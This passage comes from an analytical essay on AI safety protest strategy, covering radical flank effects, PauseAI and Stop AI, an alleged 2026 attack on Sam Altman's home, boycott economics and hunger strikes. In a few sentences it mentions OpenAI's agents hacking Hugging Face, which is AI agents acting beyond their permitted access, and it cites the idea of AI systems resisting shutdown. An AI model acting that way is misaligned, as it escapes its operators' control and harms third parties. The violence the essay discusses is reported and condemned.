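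Both mechanisms depend on whether the audience can tell the groups apart. Someone who thinks PauseAI and Stop AI are the same organisation can't see one as moderate compared with the other. The two mechanisms can also affect different people at the same time, in which case a survey of the whole public would show only the net effect.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether contrast with a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, covering the climate and animal rights movements. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group's tactics and demands were, and kept the moderate group's description constant. Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, but a radical agenda alone did not. Participants who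 read about radical tactics also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

Willer and Feinberg had also worked on *The Activist's Dilemma*, in which extreme actions lowered support for the movement. The two results are compatible, because a blockade can lower support for the group that carries it out and still benefit a moderate group that takes no part.

The 2022 experiments are limited because they made contrast easy. Participants read about two clearly separate groups side by side, and no opponent of the movement argued that the moderates were responsible for the radicals. News coverage of a real protest often names only one group or none. The experiments therefore show that contrast can happen when people know which group is which, but not how often people know this. They also can't show whether an official deciding whom to meet reacts as an online participant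 does.

### The motorway blockade

Social Change Lab tested the idea on a real campaign. From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil stopped traffic by climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so they had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again after the blockade. Both surveys asked how much people had heard about Just Stop Oil and what they thought of Friends of the Earth, an older and more conventional environmental group. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

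People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown between the two surveys tended to become more favorable toward Friends of the Earth. Public support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase that Social Change Lab equated to 1.75 million people.

Only part of that rise looks like a flank effect. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures use the survey's scales, greater awareness accounts for roughly 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. The obvious explanation for the rest is COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which opened the day before the blockade.

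The summit might also explain the link with awareness, since people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and the blockade. Social Change Lab replied that summit coverage should then have increased the same people's support for climate policy, and it found no such pattern. The reply is reasonable, but it can't replace a control group. People weren't randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, so those who noticed it may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure. The questionnaire also presented the two groups together, which encourages people to compare them, and a contrast effect depends on that comparison.

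Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could easily have been chance. There were also signs of polarisation, as greater awareness was associated with more support for the policies among people who identified with Friends of the Earth and less among those who didn't. A moderate organisation can therefore gain support from a blockade without increasing support for its policies.

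### Insulate Britain

Defenders of the positive flank effect often cite the campaign for home insulation, though the case is disputed. In the autumn of 2021, Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group later said its direct action had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with making insulation a far more prominent issue. According to Transformer, moderate groups working on insulation then made progress, and real policy changes followed.

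If that account is right, Insulate Britain achieved what Gamson called preemption, in which a group's cause advances while the group gets no acceptance. But British energy prices began to climb steeply in the same months, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed them higher in 2022. A government facing voters who couldn't pay their heating bills had good reason to care about insulation even without the blockades. Press attention alone isn't enough to credit the blockades. We would need evidence that officials took up the moderates' proposals because of the protests, such as ministers' papers or a change in who got meetings.

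Insulation was also an easy demand for moderate groups to take up, because most people have nothing against warmer houses and the moderates wanted much the same thing as the radicals. In AI, the protesters want a pause, but moderate organisations often want something else entirely, such as transparency rules. A government that met the moderates' demands would therefore not be giving the protesters even a limited pause.

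### PauseAI, Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

The AI movement gained a radical flank when Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who had met through PauseAI, helped found Stop AI to do what PauseAI forbids. Reichstadter had plenty of experience of civil resistance, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). In June 2022 he had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion decision.

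In theory, the split was useful to PauseAI because it could keep its promise to obey the law and benefit from the contrast with another organisation that blocked the doors. But when Social Change Lab tested this effect with Just Stop Oil, about 87% of British adults said they had heard of the group even before the motorway blockade. There is no sign that Stop AI is nearly as well known, and its name is easy to confuse with those of PauseAI and Stop the AI Race.

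Stop AI then faced a radical among its own members. One of the group's leaders said that Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later, in November. The group feared that he might attack OpenAI, so it contacted the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

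Stop AI distanced itself from its member about as firmly as a group can, by warning the company he might attack. Early coverage still connected the threat with the group, and Transformer wrote that the incident had raised questions about building an activist movement around AI safety at all. Within about a week, the discussion had moved from one man's alleged threat to the whole movement. This is only weak evidence that blame spread to the wider movement, because raising questions about a movement is not the same as holding it responsible.

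### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In a much more serious incident early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set a gate on fire. Prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says police found a document on him that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

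The alleged motive ties this case to AI risk more directly than any other reported in 2026. AP's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes court filings that say Moreno-Gama's writings warned of "impending extinction". His public defender called the case "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a mental health crisis. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in state court, and he also faces federal charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer attributed the episode to acute psychosis and that a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No jury had therefore heard the allegations by the summer, and if the defence is right about his state of mind, the attack is weaker evidence of where the movement's ideas lead.

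Stories about the Molotov attack often mention two shootings as well. Within 48 hours of the attack, police arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house and released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A few days before the Molotov attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026). The councilman had backed a local data centre, so the grievance was about AI, but nothing connects it with fear of superintelligence.

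The safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home, but PauseAI and Stop AI also had to explain the suspect's activity on their forums. Moreno-Gama, the suspect, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional crusade against thinking machines. PauseAI replied that anyone could join the server and that he was not a formal member. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Duffy that the attack was "the opposite of everything we stand for" (*The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, 2026). Stop AI disclosed that Moreno-Gama had raised the subject of violence on its own forum earlier in the year. The Future of Life Institute said that intimidation had "no place" in the debate (Fox News, *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*,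 2026).

OpenAI's official statement condemned violence and defended robust debate. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, went further and argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences. Some technical staff publicly disagreed, including people who work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* quotes one of them, Wolfe, who thought it bad for public discourse to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'". OpenAI benefits if its critics become quieter, so Lehane's remark is poor evidence that the public blamed them. The staff's reply is more informative, because the people who know the field best refused to treat all critics as one group.

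Outside the company, some commentators did treat them as the same. *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an article in the hostile, partisan newsletter Dossier, blamed the attack on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and others who warn about extinction. It accepted that PauseAI and Stop AI were sincere in condemning the violence but still held their ideas responsible. It suggested that people who believe extinction is at stake have little reason to stop at petitions.

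Belief in a terrible danger justifies an act only if the act reduces the danger, and killing one chief executive would leave every frontier developer in business. It would also make a treaty harder to get, since a treaty needs politicians who can safely be seen with its advocates. But there is a real tension in the movement. Pho observed in December 2026 that AI safety advocates' urgency exceeds their openness to drastic measures. Opponents can present that restraint as hypocrisy or claim that drastic action is only a matter of time.

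Officials treated the attack as a crime first. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. AP shortened the quotation and left out this condition. Abrams warns of a broader response, citing reports that law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centres as a potential security threat. Most of those opponents have nothing to do with violence or AI safety. By October, security analysts had also taken up the subject. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines the record of anti-AI violence so far.

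Some internet users cheered the attack, and a number of them compared the attacker to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. These posts are weak evidence of public opinion, because people who find an attack appalling but unremarkable don't post about it. Wasow's estimate that the 1968 riots reduced white votes for the Democrats is better evidence, although a lone attacker is very different from a wave of riots. Simpson and his colleagues included violence and property destruction among their radical tactics and still found a contrast effect, so the experiments and the historical evidence suggest different outcomes. I expect the historical evidence to be the safer guide for a real attack with a victim.

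### Leicht's objection

In September 2025, before the lockdown and the attack, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht argued against a mass movement. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he wrote that a popular strategy "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expected a broad movement to adopt crude or unworkable proposals and confuse the policy debate.

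Leicht's worry applies to PauseAI as much as to Stop AI. PauseAI is moderate compared with Stop AI, which blocks doors, but radical compared with a think tank that drafts reporting requirements. It combines a radical demand with lawful tactics, and in the 2022 experiments a radical agenda without radical tactics did not help the moderates. Think tanks might therefore suffer any embarrassment PauseAI causes without benefiting from the contrast.

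The strongest part of the objection is that an open movement can't choose its supporters, as PauseAI's Discord server showed. The claim that policymakers will confuse the groups is weaker. A civil servant who works on AI every week can probably tell a policy institute from a man on hunger strike. But a newly elected legislator may not be able to, and a lobbyist who wants to discredit the institute has no reason to explain the difference.

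PauseAI US and Social Change Lab have both addressed the same worry, though neither was replying directly to Leicht. Felix De Simone, organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with all sorts of concerns about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. He wants messages that appeal to both parties, so that AI does not become as partisan as climate change. This approach addresses muddled demands better than guilt by association, since a supporter who agrees on a treaty could still do something violent. PauseAI's published rule against illegal action is a better defence against guilt by association, because the group adopted it before there was anyone to disown.

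Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab accepts that a flank effect can help or harm a movement. She told Transformer that it can raise the profile of an issue so that every group benefits, but that violence can leave the whole movement "tarnished". She and Leicht therefore hardly disagree about violence, but they do disagree about lawful protest and nonviolent disruption, where she thinks technical and policy people underestimate the public. She also argues that the climate movement's mixture of tactics works because its groups share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. AI campaigners have no such shared goal, and screenwriters worried about their jobs and researchers worried about extinction could each see the other as an embarrassment.

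### Telling contrast from contamination

The AI case has produced plenty of accusations and no measurement of a flank effect. The useful observations would be about how people treat a moderate group after a radical action:

| Observation after a radical action | Contrast predicts | Contamination predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of a moderate group | It seems less radical, and support rises | It seems more radical, and support falls |
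| Who people think carried out the action | Most name the right group | Many blame the moderates |
| Donations and sign-ups | Moderates gain | Moderates lose, even if the radicals gain |
| Officials' behaviour | More meetings with moderates | Cancelled meetings and withdrawn endorsements |

The second row is the most informative and among the easiest to test. A study of AI protest modeled on Vandeweerdt's would need only two more questions. A day after participants read an article about a Stop AI sit-in, researchers would ask them who was responsible for it and what they think of PauseAI. A version about the Molotov attack would show whether violence changes the answers.

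Sign-ups are easier to collect, but they are harder to interpret. PauseAI's sign-ups rose to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and to 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, according to a report in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. A new direct-action group, Pull The Plug, was disrupting industry events in London that autumn, so anyone who looked only at the totals could mistake the effect of frightening news for a positive flank effect. April 2026 would be a cleaner test, because the attack has an exact date and PauseAI evidently counts its volunteers by the week. A fall in sign-ups just after 10 April, with no similar fall in other months, would support Leicht's argument. A rise would be harder to interpret, since the attack also put the risk of extinction on the front pages.

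## When a company gives in to outside pressure

A company can give in to critics it dislikes if it believes that refusing would hurt it more than agreeing. Researchers have studied this choice at lunch counters, supermarkets and clothing firms, and their work helps explain why AI companies have responded to some demands and ignored others.

### Disruption cost and concession cost

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied why some targets of the American civil rights movement gave in while others fought. In a 2006 article on businesses, and later in a book that also covered public officials, he compared two costs. The disruption cost, D, is what the target loses if the campaign goes on. The concession cost, C, is what it loses, or expects to lose, by giving in. A target tends to concede when D is larger than C.

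Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters*, summarise the four responses that Luders predicts:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low disruption cost | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
| High disruption cost | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Bystanders face the same two costs. Luders (2012), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, examines the costs to bystanders to help explain how local civil rights campaigns won anything when most white southerners opposed them. A sit-in at one lunch counter could empty the shops next door, giving their owners a reason to want a settlement.

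Some invented numbers show how much depends on the demand. Suppose a campaign would cost an AI developer $20 million over the next year: $2 million in security and lost working hours, $8 million in cancelled subscriptions, and $10 million in extra pay to attract staff who dislike the publicity. The campaigners could use that pressure to ask for any of three things:

| Demand (all figures invented) | D | C | Prediction |
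|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report with each new model | $20 million | $8 million | Concede |
| Promise to pause if every rival pauses | $20 million | $10 million | Concede |
| Halt training alone for six months | $20 million | $10,000 million | Refuse |

The campaign that wins the safety report would have to cost the company 500 times as much to win the halt, and no plausible increase in the number of marchers would raise the cost that far.

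The conditional promise has an expected cost of $10 million if a joint pause would cost the company $1,000 million and its executives see only a 1% chance of having to carry one out. That expected cost rises as rivals sign, because each signature makes a pause more likely, and the last company to sign would face close to the full $1,000 million.

The simple rule also assumes that the campaign stops once the company gives in. If a safety report satisfies only 30% of the protesters, publishing it saves the company $6 million in disruption but costs $8 million, so the company does better to refuse. This is a problem for a movement whose members disagree about what they want, because those who will keep marching until all training stops reduce what the company saves by publishing a report.

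Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's scheme against events in Northern Ireland in 1968. After television showed police beating civil rights marchers in Derry, the Unionist government offered to allocate public housing more fairly and appoint an official to hear complaints, but it did not offer equal voting rights in local elections. The offer split the movement. The moderate groups called a truce, while a student group planned another march.

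William Craig, the home affairs minister, was an exception. He stood to lose heavily whether he gave in or resisted, so he should have vacillated, but he resisted throughout and lost his post over it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that emotion and ideology should be counted alongside material losses. In AI, an executive who thinks the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier will see a halt as a betrayal of the mission as well as a loss of revenue. One who privately fears that AI will cause human extinction may find a pause less painful than the lost revenue alone would suggest.

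Another weakness is that anyone can make the model fit any outcome afterwards, by assuming that D was larger if the company conceded and that C was larger if it refused. Turner and De Fazio avoided this by reading cabinet papers and letters to see what ministers thought they stood to lose. Outsiders rarely see the equivalent papers from an AI company, so applying the model to AI involves a fair amount of guesswork about both C and D.

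### Which boycotts work

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King of Northwestern University examined boycotts of American companies that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and the attention mattered more if the company's reputation had already declined.

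*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. The sample leaves out boycotts that no newspaper reported, and the concession can be small. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that he considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which costs a carmaker almost nothing, and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring violent and sexual television shows, the company made a public reply, in the terms used earlier for AI, by buying newspaper advertisements that declared its support for traditional values.

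King distinguishes two ways of hurting a company. Market disruption reduces its income or share price, and mediated disruption damages its image through the press. Demonstrations and celebrity support brought boycotts more coverage but had no effect on the initial fall in share price, which depended mostly on the company's own characteristics. Large companies were vulnerable to both kinds of disruption. Spare resources protected a company from market disruption, while a good reputation reduced the initial fall in share price but attracted more press attention.

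Frontier developers are large and famous, so a protest against one can easily make the news. They have also raised enough money to withstand a bad quarter. Anthropic has the most to lose in reputation because it has presented itself as the careful developer. OpenAI may have been easier to pressure after its agents hacked Hugging Face, if King's finding about damaged reputations applies to AI developers.

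The old success rate may no longer hold. In an account of his work from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King suggested that companies might now do better to "wait it out", because there are so many boycotts that the public soon forgets each one. An AI company that ignores a march may be following the same strategy.

Protest can still cost companies money. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors*, cites a 4.7% drop in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that Fruit of the Loom lost in a 2009 boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. She was arguing the "yes" side of a debate, so she had no reason to include campaigns that failed. In the Honduran case, much of the pressure came from nearly 100 colleges and universities that cut or suspended their licensing agreements with the company's sportswear brand.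 It would have taken a great many individual shoppers to apply the same pressure. The company agreed to rehire the workers.

### Pressure that bypasses the state

The economist David Baron calls this kind of contest "private politics", meaning that the parties fight and settle it without relying on the law or government (*Private Politics*, 2003). Activists and companies compete for public support, bargain, and then have to uphold the bargain themselves. A private agreement can be quick, but nobody can take a company to court for breaking it. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul have the same problem, although governments arranged them.

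*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) adds a second kind of activist. A confrontational activist threatens a harmful campaign unless the company changes, while a cooperative one offers the company expertise or legitimacy. The greater the threat from the first, the harder companies compete to work with the second. This resembles the radical flank effect, except that the moderates gain favour with the company instead of the public. For an AI developer, the cooperative partner might be an organisation that tests models before release. A blockade could therefore lead to more outside testing, which is useful, even if the protesters wanted the models destroyed.

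When one company gives in, its rivals may change early to avoid being targeted next, so a campaign against a single company can shift a whole industry. Targeting one company also makes a boycott easier to join. Drivers, for example, can switch petrol stations far more easily than they can give up petrol.

### Eggs from caged hens

Animal welfare groups in the United States have used this method with unusual discipline. They ask a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If it refuses, they attack its brand through protests, advertisements and social media until it agrees, and then they stop. In September 2015 McDonald's promised to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years. More than 200 companies had made similar promises by the end of 2016.

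Luders's model fits the cage-free egg campaigns well. Cage-free eggs cost more, but eggs are a small part of the price of a meal, and a ten-year deadline spreads the expense. A campaign, however, starts damaging the brand immediately. The groups stop campaigning once a company signs, which removes nearly all of the disruption cost (D).

Companies acted on many of the promises. McDonald's finished switching to cage-free eggs in the US early, and the cage-free share of American hens rose from under 10% in 2015 to around 40% in 2024. Some other companies, including Walmart, fell behind. California and Massachusetts also passed laws against selling eggs from caged hens during those years, so the increase wasn't due only to the campaigns against companies.

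An AI campaigner could use the same method to demand a safety report, a testing agreement or a warning to users. It would not work for a pause, because a frontier developer that stops training has no substitute for its next model, whereas McDonald's could buy different eggs and keep selling breakfast.

### Genetically modified food

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) food looks more promising for those who want a halt. According to *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009), British campaigners effectively closed the country's market to GM food in the late 1990s, while a similar campaign in the United States achieved almost nothing. The paper attributes the difference to the supply chains that connected seed companies to shoppers, and to the culture in which the companies in those chains worked. *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) also treats the industry's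 structure as a main reason for the European success.

Supermarkets were the companies most vulnerable to the campaign against GM food. A handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, much of it under their own brands, and a worried shopper could easily switch to a competitor. GM ingredients saved the chains a little money but gave shoppers no benefit they could taste or see, so a supermarket had much more to lose by keeping GM food than by dropping it. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, dropped it in March 1998, and the other big chains had followed by spring 1999. Monsanto, the American seed company, would have had to give up a core business to meet the same demand, but the campaigners didn't need its agreement once its customers had stopped buying.

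The effect eventually reached the United States. According to a review of Schurman and Munro's book *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Monsanto gave up selling GM potatoes and wheat because food processors, retailers, restaurants and finally farmers feared losing customers at home and abroad.

Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in several AI protests, studied the GM campaign in 2023 for lessons about AI. He warns against overstating the supermarkets' role, because several European governments had already begun banning individual GM crops in 1997. Public opinion had also turned quickly after the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which had little to do with GM food. British opposition rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999. The supermarkets then showed politicians that shoppers didn't want the product, and an unofficial European moratorium on new approvals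 began in June 1999.

Harrison thought that campaigns against AI companies could win extra safety measures but were unlikely to stop development. He argued that the companies weren't building models for quick profit (OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022), that AI has too many uses to boycott easily, and that many people use it for free. The argument about profit is weaker now that Anthropic has public shareholders who follow its revenue, but the other two still hold.

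### Looking for the AI industry's supermarket

A group could do for AI what the supermarkets did for GM food only if the developer depended on it, it could drop the developer with little loss to itself, and the public could punish it for staying. No candidate fully meets all three conditions.

Individual subscribers can leave easily, but most will move to another frontier developer. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude moves revenue from OpenAI to Anthropic, which is also training a frontier model. A boycott like that can punish one company for its behavior, but it can't slow the industry unless people stop using frontier models altogether.

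Business customers resemble the universities in the Honduran case because a few of them spend as much as many individuals. They already care about reliability and leaks, and could require a published safety report before signing a contract. A bank seems much less likely to demand that its supplier stop improving the product.

Investors have mattered more since Anthropic's flotation gave outsiders a daily share price to watch. But most people who bought the shares did so because they expected better models, so a halt would destroy what they paid for. Index funds hold whatever shares are in an index, so they can't sell without changing their rules. Pension savers could press their funds to ask about safety, and Stop Funding Billionaires has taken roughly this approach.

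Cloud providers come closest to being indispensable, since a developer that lost its computing supplier would be in trouble within days. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three develop models themselves. Dropping AI would cost them heavily, whereas the supermarkets gave up almost nothing. PauseAI's appeal to ASML has the same weakness, since chipmakers can't replace ASML's machines but the company doesn't sell to consumers whom a campaign could turn against it.

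That leaves the skilled researchers whom AI companies want to recruit. They are scarce, can choose between employers, and often have friends who worry about AI risk. They can turn down a job and lose little by it, much as a supermarket could stop stocking GM soya. But a supermarket chain decides for millions of shoppers at once, while each researcher decides alone and another may take the job.

### Letters and marches

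The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked for the largest concession of all, a six-month halt in training across the industry. Its signatories threatened no boycott or strike if the companies refused, so the disruption amounted to some embarrassment and the time needed to reply. No developer announced a pause. In May, Google said publicly that it was training Gemini, its next major model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

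Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail, but he also said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, and a gap before the next large training run would have been normal without any letter, so his statement is only weak evidence that OpenAI was complying.

At its march on 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race made a less demanding request, for a promise to pause if the other laboratories did. Some coverage left out the condition. Futurism described the demand on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a public commitment to pause, and the purpose of the march as a complete stop to AI development. The condition makes a large practical difference, as the invented figures above suggest, and a company can more easily dismiss an unconditional demand.

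Trazzi called the march, which drew nearly 200 people, the biggest AI safety protest in American history. That is plausible, since the larger march a month earlier was in London. But 200 people marching on a Saturday did three AI companies very little harm. Further marches followed in San Francisco in July and September, and by September the route also included City Hall. The change makes sense under Luders's model, because a city government loses none of its own revenue by criticising an AI company, although it also has little power to stop one.

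### Blockades and the Stop AI trial

Stop AI asks for the most, and its sit-ins were meant to raise D directly by keeping staff out. A successful blockade of OpenAI's entrance inconveniences the company for a morning but does little to interrupt AI training, because the computers are in data centres elsewhere and employees can work from home.

Some GM campaigners did more damage by destroying crops in test fields, sometimes secretly, to make further trials too expensive. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the moratorium must have caused part of the fall, since companies had less reason to test crops they couldn't get approved. Harrison advises AI campaigners against the equivalent, sabotaging the chip supply. He thinks it would frighten off potential supporters and invite a government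 crackdown that few people would object to.

The trial of Stop AI members gave the group another way to put pressure on OpenAI. In November 2025, an investigator handed Sam Altman a subpoena on stage, so the chief executive might have to testify under oath in a case about a blockade that had delayed some employees. Stop AI presented the case as a chance for an ordinary jury to consider whether AI could cause extinction. The case was good publicity and probably helped the group more than the blockades did.

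The necessity defense was a weak way to change OpenAI's conduct. A defendant in California who claims that breaking the law was necessary has to show, among other things, that there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. People who could have marched lawfully outside the same building will struggle to show that they had no alternative. A verdict also settles only whether the defendants committed a crime, so even a court that acquits them of blocking a door can't order the company to stop training models.

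### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT is the AI campaign most like those King studied. It has a famous target and a simple request, and its supporters can act from home. Members of the group also joined the March 2026 march, and King's results suggest that a demonstration helps a boycott get coverage.

The boycott's effect is hard to judge from the number of people who pledge to leave ChatGPT. Some who sign never paid for the service, some forget to cancel, and others had already decided to switch. App downloads are also a poor measure, since a person can delete the app and keep paying, or keep the app and stop paying. A better measure would be the number of paying customers who left because of the boycott and stayed away. OpenAI could estimate that from its records, but it has no reason to help the boycotters by publishing the estimate.

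Even if OpenAI lost many subscribers, it would be under pressure only over the issue that had angered them. The earlier successes suggest tying a boycott to one demand that the company can meet without wrecking its business, and ending the boycott when the company meets it. Without such a demand, the company has no way to win its customers back.

### The day of Anthropic's flotation

The protests of 19 November 2026 had the best timing of any AI campaign so far, because reporters were already writing about Anthropic's share sale, which KQED called the largest public offering ever. More than 100 protesters gathered at the company's San Francisco headquarters, though most of them did not help block the door. Their complaints ranged from an investment bubble to laboratories doing their research with models they can't control.

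The protest came a little late to put financial pressure on Anthropic, though. A company and its banks set the price of new shares before trading begins, so a protest that day could not reduce what Anthropic received. It would have been better to raise doubts in the weeks before, when the banks were asking large investors how much they would pay.

The blockade also shows how a third party can work against protesters. The building's owner asked the police to act. In Luders's terms, a landlord with a blocked entrance can end the disruption by persuading a very valuable tenant to change its business or by calling the police, and calling the police is far easier.

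### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, and fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days. Anthropic continued developing it. Trazzi's fast outside Google DeepMind was linked to a milder request for a conditional pause, and four months later Hassabis said he would be open to one. Luders would predict this difference, since the demand that was easier to meet got the friendlier answer. But the two companies and their leaders also differed. Hassabis had signed a public statement in 2023 that called extinction from AI a global priority, so he may have been open to a pause long before the fast.

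Elliot Callender's strike in November 2026 is the most interesting case for the model, because he published his terms. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he listed eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end the protest:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a bilateral treaty.
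3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
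7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits that he has set himself.

Some reports, such as the one in Tom's Hardware, listed his demands together, which made the strike sound more ambitious than it was. If meeting any one demand is enough to end the strike, Anthropic needs to consider only the easiest one within its control, which is the warning.

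The warning would still put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because a customer who took it seriously might buy from a competitor. Callender wants it to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being switched off, say how long researchers have discussed extinction, and direct users to the Hugging Face attack. Few companies would put that on a product they sell. Callender reduces the disadvantage slightly by promising to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees.

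His other conditions reduce the pressure. Four of them would let him leave even if no one at Anthropic or in government had done anything he asked. The health limits are sensible, and it would be wrong to want him to drop them, but Anthropic can infer from them that the protest will probably end before he dies, which gives it a good reason to wait.

Reports of how long Callender had been fasting are all consistent with a start on 23 November. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, counted a fifth day on 27 November, based on daily posts that began on 23 November. TechSpot called 27 November the third day because it was describing an update that Callender had posted on his third day. A sign beside him read "day 8" on 30 November, and Pho counted a tenth day on 2 December. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days, and several others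 skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, so by his own rule none of the eight conditions had yet been met.

### Warnings to investors

Anthropic had already given investors a version of the warning that Callender wanted. Its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering, acknowledged that AI could end humanity. Securities law is a much better explanation for this disclosure than pressure from protesters.

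A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the main risks of the investment, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. This reverses the usual incentive to keep quiet about danger. Including a warning does little harm, because buyers expect a prospectus to contain pages of alarming possibilities. Leaving it out could be extremely expensive if something went wrong, especially if the company's leaders had spoken about the danger for years.

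The dates also suggest that protest is not needed to explain the wording. In March 2023, two months before PauseAI's first protest, Anthropic published its view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the subject was hardly new to its lawyers in 2026. Protest may still have influenced the wording or kept the issue in the drafters' minds.

The disclosure may even make protest less effective. King cites an earlier study in which protests hurt a company's share price more when investors learned something unexpected from them. After Anthropic's own warning, a protester who says its technology could kill everyone is telling shareholders nothing they couldn't have read before buying. Evidence of a hidden accident or a broken promise would be new to them.

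### Whether executives are the audience

Many campaigners would say that this comparison is the wrong one, because they don't expect an executive to cancel a training run after seeing a march. They are trying to reach the press and the company's employees. Trazzi invited AI company staff to join his march, and Callender, in his remark about bad press, assumed that other people would read about him.

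The reply is fair, and King's findings support the part about the press, but it is still an argument about disruption cost. Bad coverage puts pressure on a company only if customers, regulators, investors or staff act on it. If researchers respond to a protest of 100 people by refusing job offers or arguing for caution at work, the protest could harm the developer far more than the hours lost at the door.

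Campaigners can use this reply to excuse any failure. If executives ignore a march, the campaigners can say it was for the employees, and nobody outside the company can see what the employees thought. A developer could test the claim by comparing accepted job offers and resignations in the weeks before and after a protest, and by asking people who turned down its offers why they did. An outside researcher could ask students about to enter the field the same question without the company's permission.

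## Sympathetic employees, executives and boards

A march aimed at a company's staff can work only if some of them agree with the marchers and can act on it. Some people at the frontier developers share the protesters' fears, including a few who run the companies.

### What makes an insider responsive

An insider can turn a campaign's demand into a company decision if three things are true:

1. Merit: they think the demand is at least partly right.
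2. Power: they make the decision, or can influence the people who do.
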